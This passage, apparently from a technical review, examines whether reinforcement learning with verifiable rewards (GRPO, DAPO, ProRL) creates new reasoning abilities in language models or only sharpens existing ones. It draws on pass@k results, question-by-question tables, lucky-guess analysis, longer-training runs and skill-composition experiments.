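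The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models didn't. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a selection of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model hadn't and failed on four that its starting model had solved.

The evidence that a trained model's reasoning was already present in its starting model is weaker. Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the starting model assigned to each token of the trained model's answers, and found that these answers were as probable as the starting model's own more typical ones. But they used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. The result makes it plausible that the trained model writes in a style familiar to the starting model, but it doesn't establish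 that the starting model could have found every solution in a realistic number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO with five other algorithms, including PPO and RLOO. They used each one to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. On 821 new problems from the same source, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 stayed close to its initial 69.1%, ranging from 67.0% to 69.7%. GRPO reached 25.1% on pass@1 and 68.3% on pass@256. Because all six algorithms raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@256, this pattern doesn't seem specific to GRPO or its arcsine objective.

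The same experiment weakens the broader claim that starting models always score higher at large k. Training with three of the six algorithms raised pass@256 slightly above the starting model's on the new problems, and all six did so on MATH-500. In these cases, reinforcement learning greatly improved single-attempt accuracy without measurably lowering pass@256.

Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses question by question, with much larger samples. They called a question solved if at least one of a model's answers passed the check. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question for most mathematics tests, and 16,384 for some puzzles. The table gives their totals across mathematics and other subjects.

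| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by trained | Only by starting | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

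Every model lost more questions than it gained. Two copies of the same model would also differ on some questions by chance, but with about as many gains as losses. The imbalance is far too large to be chance for the two ProRL versions and Skywork, but Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be chance.

Part of the ProRL imbalance also appears in a measurement that doesn't depend on whether a model happens to sample a correct answer. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities that ProRL and its starting model assigned to solutions written by two stronger models. For questions that ProRL had lost, it consistently assigned these solutions a lower probability than its starting model did, while for questions it had gained, it assigned them a higher one.

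These losses came with large gains in reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

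Whether an ability counts as new depends on the number of attempts. If training raised a success probability from one in 8,000 to 90%, the table would usually show no change, because the starting model would probably have succeeded at least once in 8,192 attempts. A user who can make only 100 attempts would see a new ability. Conversely, a model that fails all 8,192 attempts may still have a small chance of success, since that many failures rule out only success probabilities above about 0.04%, at 95% confidence.

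Both groups found that learning from outside examples preserves or increases coverage. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning one trained to imitate R1's solutions. The distilled version stayed well above the original at every k. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model on one dataset in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. With 256 attempts at each Minerva question, the starting model solved 63% of the questions, the fine-tuned model 67%, and the DAPO model 55%. With one attempt, DAPO was ahead, at 41% against 36%. Fine-tuning has an advantage in this comparison because worked solutions can contain steps that the model would almost never sample.

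### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Mathematics tests usually check only the final answer, so pass@k counts more lucky guesses as k grows. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them with 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in 8,192 attempts at an AIME problem doesn't by itself show that a model knows how to solve it.

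*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the sharpening account, arguing that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning and that ordinary pass@k hides this improvement. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, are correct.

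Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the reasoning behind some rare successes themselves. On GSM8K, they examined problems that a model solved at least once but in less than 5% of attempts. The starting and trained models each had 25 such problems and gave at least one correct derivation for 24 and 23 of them, respectively. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found correct reasoning for five of six such problems with the starting model and four of six with the trained one. These checks show that many rare successes come from correct reasoning, but the AIME sample is too small to show how often large-k scores depend on guessing. The programming results are stronger evidence for sharpening, since a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

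GRPO's fixed points help explain how both sides could be partly right. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess and a sound derivation get the same advantage. Suppose a starting model gives a sound derivation one time in 10,000 and guesses correctly one time in 100. In 1,024 attempts, it will almost certainly give a correct answer, but it has only about a 10% chance of producing at least one sound derivation. Training then raises both kinds of success by the same factor until nearly every answer is correct. About 1% of answers then contain sound reasoning, so 1,024 attempts almost certainly include one.

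In this example, CoT-Pass@1024 would rise from 10% to nearly 100%, while ordinary pass@1024 would hardly change. Yet 99% of the model's answers would still be guesses. A network trained on many prompts can do better, because sound methods work across problems, unlike a particular lucky guess. But rewarding final answers doesn't guarantee this improvement. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a second model can tell from the reasoning alone which answer it supports. The paper concludes that rewarding answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that it influences the answer.

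### Longer training

Longer training could let a model discover new solutions or make it lose more of its old ones. Yue and colleagues continued their GRPO run without a penalty and measured the model at three points.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
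| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones. The later steps therefore mostly fitted the model to its training problems. Pass@256 fell on both sets.

The fall on the training problems matters more for the theory, because the theorems don't cover prompts that the model never trained on. Pass@256 fell by 2.9 points on the 2,000 training problems, so the model solved 58 fewer of them within 256 attempts. The theory for separate prompts rules out such a fall, but interference or sampling noise could produce it.

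Yue and colleagues also tried several ways to recover the lost pass@k. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large k, although that run stopped after 220 steps. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's also helped slightly. The trained model did not catch up with the starting model in either case, so lower token-level variety explains only part of the drop in pass@k.

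A KL penalty with β = 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. This is surprising, because the penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's behavior and is very weak at this β. The result needs repeating before it is taken as evidence against the penalty, especially since both He et al. and Plyusov et al. found that stronger penalties helped preserve success over many attempts.

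Gains in coverage can also be temporary. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 through 300 steps of DAPO training. On the 2025 AIME and Minerva, the model solved slightly more questions at some intermediate points than at the start, but fewer at the end. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Compared with the starting model, it had gained 13 questions and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300.

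ProRL's developers argue that sufficiently long training expands what a model can solve. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers accept that starting models catch up with trained ones where pretraining was already thorough, but expect expansion elsewhere. They use GRPO with a KL penalty and separate upper and lower clipping limits, and filter out groups whose rewards are all the same. They also periodically reset the reference model because, as Huang and colleagues report, the developers found that a penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

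The question-by-question counts support part of this argument. Of the 48 questions that ProRL's second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The first version kept its lead on three puzzle tasks, including one on graph coloring, up to the largest number of attempts. But outside mathematics, the second version also lost 113 questions, nearly three times as many as it gained there. Resets and a penalty therefore didn't prevent the loss of coverage in this run. We can't tell whether they reduced it, because there is no matching run without them.

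ProRL also shows that a model's wording can become more varied while its answers become less varied. During training, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Someone who monitors only token entropy could miss this narrowing and conclude that the model is still exploring. The narrowing isn't harmful in itself, since accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% at the same time.

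### Combining learned skills

A model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at several old ones. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so GRPO with 16 answers per group would need more than 10,000 groups, on average, to sample one correct answer. But if training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time. Training has only sharpened each step, but the model can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved in a practical number of samples.

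*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities by improving the model's performance on simpler tasks it can already solve and building longer chains of reasoning from them. This argument is consistent with the theorems about GRPO, which cover the training prompts but not the harder problems that become solvable as a result.

Several experiments support this view. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. It then tested them on chains of three, longer than any in training.

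| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These percentages are averages over eight attempts. They show that the skill transfers to longer chains, but the models might already have been able to solve those chains before, given enough attempts.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions to Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each expression forms a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The trained models handled problems with more numbers than those in training and built trees of new shapes, so they were reusing parts of earlier solutions. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and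 right-heavy trees remained difficult.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities by giving models up to 512 attempts. It used the same reinforcement learning data on two starting models, one fine-tuned on separate skills and the other on problems that already combined them. The model that had learned the separate skills improved with training, and it kept its lead over its starting version even when both were given many attempts. In the other case, the starting model caught up with the trained one after only 32 attempts, because it had already learned the combinations and training only made them more likely. Whether the same algorithm and data add new abilities or sharpen existing ones can therefore depend on the starting model.

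However, knowing the separate skills isn't always enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. When the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on the longer ones. Without them, it produced no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine text-transforming functions it already knew.

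The two experiments could differ in how often their starting models combined skills by chance. If one model succeeds once in 100 attempts and another once in a million, GRPO can reinforce the first model's successes but will probably never sample one from the second. Sampling a very large number of attempts from both starting models would test this explanation.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates how much the starting rate matters. On chains of four text transformations, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With a simpler set of functions that never change the text's length, accuracy was 48% after supervised training and 61% after reinforcement learning. The direct runs failed despite using up to twice as many training tokens.

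A trainer can also raise the starting rate by choosing easier problems first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes such a curriculum because models learn nothing in standard training from problems on which every attempt fails. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills might not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on the combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

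Training helps much less when a problem needs a different kind of solution instead of a new combination of known steps. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After training, they passed every test on 60% to 70% of problems with new combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity. They still solved almost no problems with a different kind of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. In *OMEGA* (2025), models also solved almost no mathematics problems that required an unfamiliar strategy. They struggled to combine skills even when they had mastered each one separately, so the success with new combinations in programming may not carry over to mathematics.
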